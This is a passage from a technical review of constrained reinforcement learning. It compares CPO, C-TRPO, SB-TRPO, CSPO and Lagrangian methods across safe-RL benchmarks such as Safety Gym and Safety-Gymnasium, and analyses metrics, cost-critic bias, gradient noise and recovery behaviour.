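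SB-TRPO's rank on Car Goal depends heavily on the measure. Among the eleven methods, it ranks seventh for safety probability, sixth for mean cost, fourth for mean reward and second for safe reward. Wagner and colleagues highlight the best safe reward among methods that are safe in at least 50% of episodes, and SB-TRPO wins by that rule. FOCOPS would win if the threshold were 25%, while at 70% SB-TRPO would no longer qualify and TRPO-Lag would win with a safe reward of 0.23. The 50% threshold is arbitrary for this task, and it seems far too low for a robot that works near people.

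Safe reward is also flawed when returns are negative, because an episode with a violation counts as zero and so scores higher than a safe episode with a return of −1. In the study, raising CPO's cost limit from 0 to 15 on Swimmer Velocity reduced its safety probability from 99% to 0.1% but increased its safe reward from −3.8 to 0.0014, although neither policy was useful.

The higher limit made the trust region methods much more capable on other tasks. The cells below give the safe reward and the safety probability.

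| Method and cost limit | Car Circle | Point Push | Point Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, 0 | 0.96; 99% | −1.2; 77% | −1.3; 86% |
| CPO, 15 | 8.3; 54% | 0.24; 61% | 0.29; 69% |
| C-TRPO, 0 | 0.54; 97% | −1.4; 83% | −2.2; 88% |
| C-TRPO, 15 | 11; 69% | 0.48; 58% | 1.2; 66% |
| SB-TRPO | 7.5; 99% | 0.33; 79% | 1.6; 68% |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that a positive limit makes policies less safe without a matching gain in reward. This is true of the Lagrangian methods on Car Circle, where TRPO-Lag became both less safe and less rewarding, but not of CPO and C-TRPO, whose safe rewards on that task rose about ninefold and twentyfold. On Point Goal, C-TRPO with a limit of 15 came close to SB-TRPO on both measures. SB-TRPO's advantage there seems to come largely from how it handles the zero limit, under which CPO and C-TRPO spend most of their time in recovery. But on Car Circle, no version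 of CPO or C-TRPO came near SB-TRPO's combination of 7.5 and 99%.

CPO can still perform well with a cost limit of zero. On Hopper Velocity, it had no violations and a mean reward of 880, compared with 860 for SB-TRPO. C-TRPO also had no violations, but its mean reward was only 4.

The experiments don't isolate the new update rule, because SB-TRPO's other settings also differed from CPO's. It used 50 conjugate gradient iterations instead of 15, a fifth of the damping, and a line search of up to 100 attempts instead of 15. It also estimated advantages from the observed returns, without the critics that the baselines used. Adding critics, with the required share of cost reduction kept at 0.75, raised SB-TRPO's safe reward on Car Goal from 1.4 to 5.9 but lowered its safety probability from 66% to 40%. Raising the share to 0.8 then brought the figures to 2.3 and 62%. Wagner and colleagues conclude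 that the two versions offer similar trade-offs after this adjustment, which looks about right for the navigation tasks. They also tried several values of the share for their own method, but ran the baselines with the default settings of a software library that researchers normally use with positive limits.

### CSPO and the speed of recovery

To offset the lag of a Lagrangian multiplier, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a correction that acts as soon as the cost exceeds the limit. If $c$ is the excess, $b$ the gradient of the surrogate cost return and $\nu$ the ordinary multiplier, the algorithm uses

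$$\nu_{\text{eff}}=\nu+f\,\frac{\max(0,c)}{\|b\|^2}$$

where $f$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

The formula comes from the shortest step back to the limit. If cost were linear in the parameters, that step would be $-cb/\|b\|^2$, with length $c/\|b\|$. CPO computes a similar step when checking whether the trust region reaches the limit, but it measures distance by KL divergence, whereas CSPO uses the Euclidean distance between parameters. $f$ is the fraction of the excess that the step should remove.

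Suppose the excess is 0.5 and $f=0.3$. If $b=(2,0)$, as in the worked example for CPO, the correction adds 0.0375 to the multiplier. If $b=(0.2,0)$, it adds 3.75. This correction is 100 times larger but multiplies a gradient ten times smaller, so the push on the parameters is ten times as strong. CSPO therefore corrects more strongly when the cost changes more slowly.

The correction and its gradient are zero whenever the policy meets the limit, so the correction doesn't change which policies satisfy the conditions for a constrained optimum. Belouadah and colleagues also prove that a small enough gradient step lowers the cost if the excess is above a threshold proportional to $1/f$. Below that threshold, the reward gradient can still outweigh the correction.

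CSPO trains with a clipped loss like PPO's, and the optimiser multiplies each gradient by a learning rate of 0.0003. In practice, the correction therefore sets the weight of cost relative to reward, not the length of the step, and $f$ isn't the fraction that an update removes. The detailed outline of the algorithm also leaves out a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ when it computes $\|b\|$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this omission would make the correction 10,000 times as large before the code clips and smooths it, so the clipping bounds may determine the correction more than the slope of the cost does.

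Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven baselines on five locomotion and four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, training for 10 million steps with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. They report the reward and cost over the last 100 of 500 training epochs. CSPO's cost was below 25 on all nine tasks. On PointGoal it earned a reward of 23.8, compared with 22.6 for CPO and 19.3 for C-TRPO. On PointButton, where the robot has to press the right buttons, it earned 10.2, compared with 7.0 for CPO and 6.5 for C-TRPO. The exception was HalfCheetah, where CSPO earned less than C-TRPO (2,008 compared with 2,749) at the same cost of about 15.

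Both trust region methods had trouble with the four navigation tasks, where CPO's costs ranged from 25.0 to 33.3 and C-TRPO's from 24.8 to 34.8. These may not be fair tests of the original algorithms, because all the methods ran in OmniSafe. As described earlier, its CPO code mixes units and has a sign error in the formula for the multiplier.

The strict cost limit also affects the ranking. Belouadah and colleagues highlight the best reward among methods that meet the limit. On CarGoal, PPO-Lag earned 27.7 at a cost of 26.8, and CSPO earned 27.1 at a cost of 24.0. PPO-Lag would rank first if a cost 10% over the limit were acceptable.

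The study adds three measures of what happens during training:

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs with an average cost above the limit, counted after the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation to the return below the limit.
- Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before the violation.

On PointGoal, CSPO took 3.1 epochs on average to return to the limit, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lag and 21.5 for FOCOPS. It was the fastest of six methods on six of the nine tasks. APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian without adjusting for the slope of the cost, was the fastest on the other three. Reward preservation was close to 1 for most methods on most tasks, so it barely distinguishes them.

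Time to safety ignores the size of a violation, so a cost of 25.1 for four epochs counts as worse than a cost of 100 for three. It also makes frequent brief violations look better than a single long one. On PointButton, CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lag (3.7 epochs compared with 5.1) but had more violations (104 compared with 83). Cost regret would have captured both size and duration. The table of recovery measures leaves out CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO, so it provides no evidence that CSPO recovers faster than a trust region method.

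To test how the cost gradient affects recovery, Belouadah and colleagues grouped violations on three locomotion tasks by the size of the gradient. On Ant, recovery took 3.6 epochs where the gradient was small and 5.3 where it was large, and the other two tasks showed the same pattern. They attribute the slower recovery to CSPO's gentler correction where the gradient is large. This explanation fits the formula, but those violations may also have been larger to begin with, and they didn't control for this.

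They set $f$ to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. A version that automatically adjusts $f$ complied with the limit about as well but didn't consistently earn more reward. The gain over the closest competitor is modest. On PointGoal, APPO earned a reward of 23.1 within the limit, and its uncertainty range overlaps with CSPO's.

### Agreement and changes of rank

The most consistent finding is that a Lagrange multiplier that adjusts slowly leads to more violations during training. Achiam and colleagues saw this in 2017, and it is supported by the results of Milosevic and colleagues, who had no stake in CPO's success. TRPO-Lag ended within the limit on average, but its regret was higher than CPO's on all eight tasks, ranging from 5% higher on PointPush to more than nine times as high on Humanoid.

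The studies by Milosevic and colleagues and by Belouadah and colleagues have six task names in common, and both used five seeds and 10 million steps. The table compares CPO and C-TRPO on five of these tasks, with reward and cost in each cell. On the sixth, HalfCheetah, C-TRPO had a reward of 2,834 and a cost of 20.0 in the first study, and a reward of 2,749 and a cost of 15.3 in the second.

| Task | CPO, Milosevic et al. | CPO, Belouadah et al. | C-TRPO, Milosevic et al. | C-TRPO, Belouadah et al. |
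|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,107; 25.1 | 3,056; 19.6 | 3,099; 18.8 | 3,043; 18.0 |
| Humanoid | 5,570; 16.2 | 6,213; 18.3 | 5,513; 12.2 | 5,451; 15.9 |
| Hopper | 1,696; 25.7 | 1,639; 28.1 | 1,669; 20.4 | 1,597; 23.2 |
| PointGoal | 20.4; 28.2 | 22.6; 26.9 | 20.9; 29.6 | 19.3; 24.8 |
| CarButton | 1.1; 33.5 | 0.85; 33.3 | 1.0; 36.8 | 0.65; 34.8 |

In both studies, C-TRPO had lower cost and lower reward than CPO on the three locomotion tasks in the table, and both methods were well over the cost limit on CarButton. On PointGoal, C-TRPO had higher reward and higher cost than CPO in its own authors' study, but lower reward and lower cost in the other.

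The cost limit can also change which method does better. On the four tasks that Wagner and colleagues tested at limits of both zero and 15, CPO had a higher safe reward than C-TRPO when the limit was zero, and C-TRPO had the higher safe reward when it was 15. At the limit of 15, however, both methods had a safe reward of practically zero on Swimmer Velocity.

PCPO's ranking against CPO changes even more. On RacecarCircle with a positive limit, PCPO earned a reward of 6.9 and CPO earned 29.8. On Car Circle with a limit of zero, PCPO earned 12 at a mean cost of 4.4, and CPO earned 0.96 at a mean cost of 0.98. The robots differ, so the limit may not be the only cause, but PCPO's higher reward at a limit of zero makes sense because it has no recovery phase that ignores reward.

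The same baseline can perform very differently in different studies. On PointGoal, PPO-Lag's reward was 9.4 in Milosevic and colleagues' experiments and 21.8 in Belouadah and colleagues', with a cost of about 22 in both. On HalfCheetah, its reward was higher in the first study, at 3,034 compared with 1,841 in the second. The PointGoal difference of 12.4 is almost three times the difference between CSPO and C-TRPO on that task, so a new method's lead over a baseline may depend as much on who ran the baseline as on the method.

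## Benchmark comparisons of many algorithms

In benchmark studies, researchers test many algorithms on the same tasks, usually without a new algorithm of their own to promote. Ray and colleagues at OpenAI published Safety Gym, a benchmark for constrained reinforcement learning, in November 2019. CPO did worse than the Lagrangian methods, the reverse of the result in the 2017 CPO paper. Achiam was lead author on the CPO paper and joint first author on the benchmark, so any bias would presumably have favoured CPO.

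### Safety Gym

Safety Gym's 18 environments combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The point robot turns and drives on a flat plane, the car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs and twelve controls. The tasks are to reach a series of goals, press whichever button lights up, or push a box to a goal. Depending on the environment, the robot must avoid hazardous areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, or the wrong buttons. Level 2 has many more obstacles than level 1. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

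Ray and colleagues compared TRPO and PPO without a cost limit, a Lagrangian version of each, and CPO without cost shaping. They tuned the settings by hand and trained with three seeds, for 10 million steps on the point robot and car and 100 million on Doggo. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, each step with an unsafe interaction had a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 25 per episode.

They measured the final policy's return and cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 corresponds to an average cost of 25 per episode. To combine results across environments, they divided each result by PPO's. For the final cost, they used only the excess over the limit. If the limit is 25, PPO's cost is 125 and another algorithm's is 75, the other algorithm has a violation of 50/100, or 0.5. A run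 below the limit counts as zero, so it can't offset a run above it.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO had 41% less excess cost than PPO. Both Lagrangian methods had at least 97% less than PPO, but they earned less than half of CPO's return. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that meets the cost limit above any that breaks it, and by that rule CPO comes last of the three constrained methods.

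Results varied widely between robots, which the averages don't show. On the point robot, CPO matched PPO's return with about a third of PPO's excess cost. On Doggo, CPO's excess cost was 7% higher than PPO's and its return was 45% lower. The two Lagrangian methods stayed close to the cost limit on Doggo, but their returns were 0.00 and 0.05, so none of the three constrained methods learned to do Doggo's tasks safely.

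CPO's results surprised Ray and colleagues. They inferred that approximation errors stop CPO from meeting the limit, and that these environments are harder than the ones in the 2017 paper. But they also point out that the Lagrangian methods enforced the limit despite their own approximation errors, so the explanation is incomplete.

### Speed limits and obstacles

CPO did better in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym. The paper introduced new versions of 16 algorithms and a larger set of tasks. Its single-agent results cover 20 navigation tasks, mostly similar to Safety Gym's, and six velocity tasks, where the cost comes from going too fast. The cost limit was again 25. This table shows mean reward as a fraction of PPO's and mean cost as a multiple of the limit.

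| Method | Navigation tasks over the limit | Mean reward, navigation | Mean cost, navigation | Velocity tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 12 of 20 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 0 of 6 |
| PCPO | 11 of 20 | 0.40 | 1.17 | 0 of 6 |
| TRPO-Lag | 12 of 20 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 2 of 6 |
| PPO-Lag | 6 of 20 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1 of 6 |

CPO and TRPO-Lag did about equally well on navigation, while PPO-Lag met the limit more often but earned much less reward. On the velocity tasks, CPO was the more reliable of the two trust region methods, since TRPO-Lag's cost on the humanoid was 2.4 times the limit. Ji and colleagues also found that PPO-Lag's costs during training were far above or far below the limit more often than CPO's. This agrees with what Achiam and colleagues reported about slow multipliers.

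OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of results for that library, shows the same split between velocity tasks, which limit speed, and navigation tasks, which have obstacles. After 10 million steps, CPO was under the cost limit of 25 on all six velocity tasks and over it on all eight navigation tasks, where its mean cost was 40. PCPO exceeded the limit on seven of the navigation tasks, with a mean cost of 43 across the eight. TRPO-Lag exceeded it on six, three of them by less than 2, and its mean cost was 29. On the velocity tasks, PCPO earned 9% to 40% less reward than CPO. These results are weaker evidence about CPO as published, because OmniSafe's code has the mismatched units and the sign error described earlier.

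Two methods in the OmniSafe results met the limit on all 14 tasks. They are versions of TRPO and PPO that end the episode once its cost reaches the limit. On PointButton1, the TRPO version earned a reward of 9.5, compared with 4.0 for CPO. Ending the episode early is simple in a simulator, but a real robot can do it only if stopping is always safe.

Faulty code can't fully explain CPO's trouble with navigation. Ji and colleagues ran CPO from three code libraries on four navigation tasks, and it exceeded the limit in all twelve cases. The size of the excess did depend on the code:

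| CPO code | Cost as a multiple of the limit, four tasks | PointGoal1: reward relative to PPO | PointGoal1: cost relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 1.10–1.75 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| Ray and colleagues | 1.99–3.65 | 0.81 | 1.99 |
| Gronauer | 1.25–3.30 | 0.28 | 2.05 |

TRPO-Lag's costs on these tasks were between 0.63 and 1.29 times the limit in all three libraries. Much of the difference between the 2019 and 2023 conclusions about CPO could therefore come from the code.

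### A limit of zero, and tuning for every task

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) set the cost limit to zero and used a trust region radius of 0.02 for every method. It tested a wider range of robots, including arms and a drone, with two seeds each. The table covers tasks where the robot must reach goals among eight stationary hazards. Each cell gives the final reward and cost.

| Robot | TRPO, no limit | CPO | PCPO | TRPO-Lag |
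|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.2; 7.5 | 25.9; 3.2 | 24.9; 3.7 | 25.5; 2.5 |
| Drone | 19.6; 1.7 | 18.4; 1.0 | 5.0; 0.2 | 17.5; 1.0 |
| Ant | 59.4; 8.0 | 60.2; 8.1 | 60.4; 8.9 | 35.0; 2.8 |
| Three-joint arm | 19.9; 23.9 | 16.3; 22.1 | 21.5; 16.3 | 6.1; 2.1 |
| Humanoid | 11.7; 8.2 | 12.0; 6.1 | 11.7; 6.8 | 6.1; 7.7 |

None of the methods reached zero cost. CPO more than halved the cost on the point robot, but on the ant it behaved much like TRPO, which has no cost limit. On the humanoid, contrary to the general pattern, CPO had both more reward and less cost than TRPO-Lag, though with two seeds this could be chance.

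With a cost limit of zero, the ant trained with CPO earned as much reward as it did without a limit. This is odd, because CPO should spend much of its time in recovery at that limit and earn little reward, as it did on Wagner and colleagues' navigation tasks. The result suggests that the cost constraint hardly affected CPO's updates. The cause could be a poor estimate of the cost gradient or a problem in the code, and the published rewards and costs fit both.

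CPO met its limit on a larger share of tasks in Gronauer's *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (2022) than in the other benchmarks, though TRPO-Lag usually earned more reward. Bullet-Safety-Gym has 16 tasks, including versions of the Circle and Gather tasks from the CPO paper. Of the 16, CPO, again without cost shaping, met the limit on 13, PCPO on 14 and TRPO-Lag on 13. On average, CPO earned 35% of the reward of unconstrained TRPO, PCPO 34% and TRPO-Lag 48%.

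On Gather, CPO met the cost limit with all four robots, while TRPO-Lag exceeded it with two. On Circle, both methods met the limit with every robot, but TRPO-Lag earned 74% to 96% of TRPO's reward and CPO only 33% to 72%. Gronauer's results therefore support the 2017 claim that CPO can control costs on tasks like these, but not the idea that it generally outperforms a Lagrangian method.

The compliance figures somewhat overstate how well all the constrained methods keep to the limit. For each task, Gronauer tried nine combinations of settings per method and reported the one with the highest return among those that met the limit. Someone training a real robot would not get nine attempts. The settings tested may also have limited CPO's reward, since its largest trust region radius was 0.001, while TRPO-Lag could use 0.01.

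### Possible reasons for the clash with the 2017 paper

**Random layouts** are unlikely to be the main reason CPO exceeds the cost limit on some tasks. They could contribute, because a robot that faces new obstacles in every episode has to generalise. Ji and colleagues link unstable performance to randomness in the tasks, and CPO's good results on velocity tasks fit this explanation. But in their results, CPO exceeded the limit on four of the five Circle tasks, where the cost comes from crossing walls, and on only one of the five Push tasks, which have scattered hazards. Training the same robot on the same task with fixed and with random layouts would test the explanation properly.

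Cost shaping gave CPO a safety margin in the 2017 experiments that it didn't have in Safety Gym. Without cost shaping, CPO exceeded the limit only slightly on the 2017 tasks and mostly met it in Bullet-Safety-Gym. The lack of cost shaping may have contributed to CPO's failure in Safety Gym, but CPO can meet the limit without it.

Discounting could matter because CPO's theory limits the discounted cost, whereas the benchmarks add up the undiscounted cost over the whole episode. With $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that incurs a cost of 1 on 25 evenly spaced steps out of 1,000 has a total cost of 25 but a discounted cost of about 2.5, and costs late in the episode hardly count.

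Implementations such as OmniSafe avoid the worst of this by measuring the excess from full episodes and weighting every step in the batch equally. But the cost gradient still comes from discounted advantages, and CPO uses that gradient to calculate how large a correction the measured excess needs. A Lagrangian method doesn't need the gradient and the measured excess to match, because its multiplier keeps rising until the measured cost falls. This would explain why CPO suffers more, but it is a conjecture. The Bullet-Safety-Gym results are evidence against a strong version of it, since Gronauer also combined $\gamma=0.99$ with undiscounted limits.

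Gronauer found that every algorithm was very sensitive to its settings, and that no single configuration met the cost limits consistently across tasks. Gronauer attributes CPO's success to gradually reducing the random noise in the robot's actions to zero during training. This is plausible because constant noise can push a robot into a hazard even when the intended action was safe. However, Gronauer also used different tasks and a different simulator, and tuned the settings for each task, so the comparison with Safety Gym can't isolate the effect of noise. An inaccurate cost critic could also explain the difference in results.

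The overall Safety Gym averages combine 54 training runs per algorithm, and the gap between violations of 0.593 and 0.018 is too large to result from using too few seeds. Results on single tasks are much less certain. On PointGoal1, with a limit of 25, CPO's mean cost was 28 with Ji and colleagues' code, 29 in OmniSafe's results and about 50 with Ray and colleagues' code. Tetteh and Fleming got 19, most of which came from a small share of very bad episodes, so an average over a few test episodes depends heavily on how many of the bad ones it includes.

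### How the measure changes the ranking

Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate as a measure of safety during training because it counts every unsafe step, including those within the limit. They acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish a steady cost from one that swings between very high and very low. They also point out that the cost rate of methods like CPO can only fall so far, because these methods discard old data and have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

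Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure of how long violations last. Each episode's score is its longest unbroken run of costly steps divided by the episode's length. A robot that spends 30 of 1,000 steps in a hazard scores 0.03 if those steps are consecutive and 0.001 if they are all separate, although the total cost is the same. The measure averages the worst score from each batch over a third of training. For their main results, Eckel and colleagues averaged only the worst tenth of batches.

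The comparison covered five algorithms on PointGoal1, with three seeds and a limit of 25. The table shows three of the algorithms. SAC-Lag is a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old data.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost | Cost rate in training | Consecutive costly steps, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | −1.6 | 27.1 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| CPO | −0.4 | 42.6 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
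| SAC-Lag | 25.7 | 57.1 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Even with the other two algorithms included, a different algorithm does best on each safety measure. TRPO-Lag has the lowest final cost, CPO the lowest cost rate and SAC-Lag the shortest violations. CPO's cost rate corresponds to a cost of about 10 per episode, well within the limit, yet its final policies averaged 42.6. In the final tests, half of CPO's episodes had no cost and the other half averaged 85. Its negative reward also suggests that the robot incurred little cost during training partly because it hardly attempted the task.

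On all three Safety-Gymnasium tasks that Eckel and colleagues tried, CPO had a lower cost rate and shorter violations during training than TRPO-Lag. Its violations were shorter in each third of training. In Safety Gym, however, CPO's normalised cost rate was more than twice TRPO-Lag's.

The comparison with SAC-Lag is less fair because a batch contained only one episode for SAC-Lag but 10 or 20 for CPO and TRPO-Lag. The worst of ten episodes will usually be worse than a single one.

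The new measure can also give a good score to a policy that breaks the limit. Eckel and colleagues designed a small task in which a robot has to go around a forbidden region, with a limit of 5 costly steps in an episode of 50. On one version, TRPO-Lag learned to drive straight through the region, at a cost of 9 in every episode. It scored $9/50=0.18$ in the last third of training, which is better than the 0.30 scored by CPO, whose final cost was just under the limit. They therefore recommend reading the measure together with the cost per episode.

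## Studies of why violations happen

In benchmarks, CPO often exceeds its cost limit on navigation tasks, but a final score does not separate the effects of cost-critic errors, noise in the cost gradient, recovery steps and the shift in visited states. A few studies changed or measured one of these factors at a time.

### Cost estimates that are too low

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace violations to cost critics that underestimate cost. They trained CPO and a PID Lagrangian method, whose multiplier also responds to the current excess and how fast the cost is rising. On several simulated tasks, both methods' critics consistently predicted less than the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy.

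One explanation is that the lowest of several noisy cost estimates tends to be too low. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 2, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 or 3. The lower estimate is 1 in three cases out of four, so it averages 1.5. In Q-learning, the critic's training target contains this minimum, so the error also spreads from one state to the next.

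This explanation fits CPO less well, because CPO's critic learns to predict the cost of the policy that produced the data, and its training doesn't involve taking a minimum. For methods like CPO, Gao and colleagues adapt an argument from TD3, an algorithm designed to avoid overestimated rewards, but they start by assuming that noise has made some of the estimates too low. A simpler cause may be that a new network predicts values near zero, which is too low whenever there are costs, and that its predictions lag when costs rise.

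The effect of a critic's error also depends on which states it occurs in. If the critic is 2 too low in every state, the one-step advantage estimate $c_t+\gamma\hat V_C(s_{t+1})-\hat V_C(s_t)$ rises by $2(1-\gamma)=0.02$ for every action when $\gamma=0.99$. This doesn't change how actions compare, so the cost gradient stays the same. CPO measures how far cost exceeds the limit using the episodes themselves, so the error doesn't affect that either. But suppose the critic is 2 too low only in the state just after the warehouse robot cuts through the forbidden zone. The estimated cost of cutting through is then 1.02 instead of 3, which makes it look safer than swinging wide, at 1.75. Gao and colleagues plot a single difference between estimated and true cost over time, which doesn't distinguish these two cases.

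Their remedy, MICE, adds an extra cost to states that resemble past danger. It stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, compressed by a random projection. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{l_i^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001$$

where $l_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th of them. If all ten are at a distance of 0.01, the extra cost is 3.0. At 0.1 it is 0.95, and at 1 it is 0.1. MICE normalises this number, multiplies it by a weight $\beta$ and adds it to the real cost. The extra cost depends on the state and not on the action, so it works through later steps: an action looks worse if it leads towards places where the robot got into trouble.

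The weight goes up when the critic's predictions are too low and down when they are too high. MICE also multiplies it by $\gamma^n$ at update $n$, so the extra cost fades and the critic can converge to the true values. At $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 0.03 by update 350, roughly when the ant in the 2017 experiments learned to run and the Lagrangian method's cost spiked. As written, the formula leaves little protection against hazards that appear late in training. The memory also holds only states from the previous iteration, so a hazard drops out once the policy stops visiting it.

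Gao and colleagues trained with six seeds for 10 million steps, with a cost limit of 25. They report that adding MICE to CPO reduced violations on navigation and velocity tasks while keeping reward about the same or better. On CarGoal1, however, plain CPO earned more reward but exceeded the limit. They present these results mostly as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

Two further experiments test the explanation. In the first, replacing the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. This fits the idea that errors matter when they differ between states. The second trained two cost critics and used the higher prediction, the reverse of TD3's remedy for overestimated rewards. With the PID Lagrangian method on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, this reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. MICE's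 estimates were closer to the true values, and it complied better with the limit.

However, MICE also discourages the policy from going near known hazards, much like the cost shaping in the 2017 paper. That would reduce violations even if the critic were accurate. A cleaner test would train CPO with nearly exact cost values and count the violations that remain. A simulator can provide these values by running many episodes from the same state.

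### Noisy cost gradients

Achiam and colleagues had a different problem. At $\kappa=1$, an overestimated cost gradient led to unsafe steps on the ant and humanoid. The point robot was not sensitive to this setting. They mention the problem in a note on tuning but give no curves for it.

In generalised advantage estimation, lowering $\kappa$ reduces noise but increases bias. If each later step has an independent 5% chance of a cost of 1, whatever the robot does now, and $\gamma=0.995$, the randomness in those steps gives a single advantage estimate a standard deviation of 2.2 at $\kappa=1$, 0.54 at 0.92 and 0.25 at 0.5. Detecting an action with a true cost advantage of 1 would then take many samples at $\kappa=1$ but only a few at $\kappa=0.5$.

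A low $\kappa$ makes the advantage estimate depend more on the critic. If the critic's estimate for the next state is too low by $e$ and its other estimates are correct, the advantage estimate is too low by $\gamma(1-\kappa)e$. For the robot that has just cut through the zone, with $e=2$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this error is 0.99 at $\kappa=0.5$, 0.10 at $\kappa=0.95$ and zero at $\kappa=1$. Lowering $\kappa$ to reduce noise therefore exposes CPO to the errors that Gao and colleagues describe.

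Noise also makes the estimated gradient longer, because errors in thousands of components add to its squared length whatever their sign. In the earlier worked example, the true cost gradient is $b=(2,0)$, so its squared length is 4. If the policy had 9,000 parameters, about as many as the humanoid policy has, and each component of $b$ had noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the squared length of the estimated gradient would rise to about $4+9{,}000\times0.05^2=26.5$.

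Suppose the policy is over its limit by 0.5. With the true gradient, $c^2/s$ would be 0.0625, above the threshold of 0.04, and CPO would take a recovery step. Noise in the gradient lowers $c^2/s$ to 0.009, so the limit appears reachable and CPO takes an ordinary step instead. It predicts that this step will remove the whole excess and also raise reward. But the part of the step meant to lower cost achieves only 15% of the predicted reduction, and the part that raises reward also raises cost, so the true excess grows from 0.5 to about 0.61. The line search is unlikely to catch this because it uses the same batch. This may be what happened to the ant and the humanoid, although Achiam and colleagues didn't analyse it.

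Wagner and colleagues got a different result with $\kappa=1$. Their main version of SB-TRPO uses observed returns without critics. With the same required share of cost reduction, it was safer than a version with critics but earned less reward, and it needed less than a tenth of the computation. The result may differ because they mostly used point robots and cars, and the 2017 point robot wasn't sensitive to $\kappa$ either. It may also differ because SB-TRPO requires a share of the largest predicted cost reduction. If the cost gradient is twice as large as it should be, the requirement and the prediction both double, so the step stays the same. CPO compares the gradient with a separately measured excess, so an error in the gradient's scale changes its step.

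### Noise near the limit

According to Milosevic and colleagues, CPO tends to oscillate around the cost limit because its estimates are noisy and because the constraint affects the update only when the policy is close to the limit. In their noise test on the Ant velocity task, random errors in the predicted cost values also raised C-TRPO's regret.

The added errors averaged zero, so an algorithm can violate its limit more often even if its cost estimates aren't too low on average. This is partly because cost regret counts only the time above the limit, so swings in cost add to it even if they average out. Optimisation makes this worse, because an algorithm that seeks the highest reward among policies with a predicted cost below the limit will tend to choose policies whose cost it has underestimated. The noise test covered one task and one algorithm, so it doesn't show whether CPO is more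 sensitive to noise than C-TRPO.

A safety margin helps whatever the source of the error. If training targets a cost of 25 and the actual cost varies around that target with a standard deviation of 2, the policy exceeds a limit of 25 half the time. With a target of 20, it does so about 0.6% of the time. C-TRPO's recovery rule creates such a margin by lowering the cost to 80% of the limit before it optimises reward again. Ordinary steps can then use up the margin, but C-TRPO's barrier slows them down as they approach the limit.

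Milosevic and colleagues tested the barrier and the recovery rule separately. The barrier reduced regret more than the rule did, and the rule slightly lowered C-TRPO's reward. They also varied the barrier's strength on the Ant task. Up to a strength of 1, a stronger barrier made C-TRPO keep more strictly to the limit without lowering the reward. Above 1, the reward fell, partly because the barrier term is noisier than the KL divergence.

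C-TRPO had 82% less regret than CPO on Ant, even though neither the barrier nor the recovery rule makes the cost critic more accurate. Preventing most of the violations on that task therefore doesn't require a better critic. On PointGoal, PointPush and CarButton, however, C-TRPO had about as much regret as CPO, so something else must cause most of the violations there.

### Time lost to recovery

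Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between policy updates and the reward gradient at a cost limit of zero. Most CPO and C-TRPO updates were at about 90° or more, and an update above 90° is predicted to lower reward. On Car Circle, most SB-TRPO updates were at between 60° and 70°. At 65°, a small step raises reward 42% as fast as a step of the same length along the gradient.

Some of SB-TRPO's updates were at a larger angle to the direction that lowers cost fastest than those of CPO and C-TRPO. The measured angles stayed well below 75°, so these updates still lowered the predicted cost.

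The angles would be easier to interpret alongside TRPO's, since TRPO's updates don't follow the reward gradient exactly either. TRPO multiplies the gradient $g$ by $H^{-1}$. If $H$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.1, and $g=(1,1)$, the step is at 39° to $g$. Ordinary CPO steps can also be more than 90° from the reward gradient, so counting the recovery steps would test more directly whether CPO spends most of its time in recovery.

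In these experiments, recovery explains lost reward better than it explains violations. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO, CPO and C-TRPO were almost equally safe, but SB-TRPO earned far more reward. More training doesn't seem to solve this, since Wagner and colleagues report that the baselines levelled off while SB-TRPO could continue to improve. On Point Button, SB-TRPO was still improving in both reward and safety after more than twice as much training.

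### The size of the step

The most direct test of the KL limit would be to change the trust region radius $\delta$ and keep everything else fixed, but none of the experiments described here did this. Achiam et al., Gao et al. and Wagner et al. each ran CPO with $\delta=0.01$ on every task. Other studies used different radii, such as $10^{-4}$ for PCPO and 0.02 in GUARD, but their tasks and code also differed. Gronauer tuned the settings for each task and reported only the best combination.

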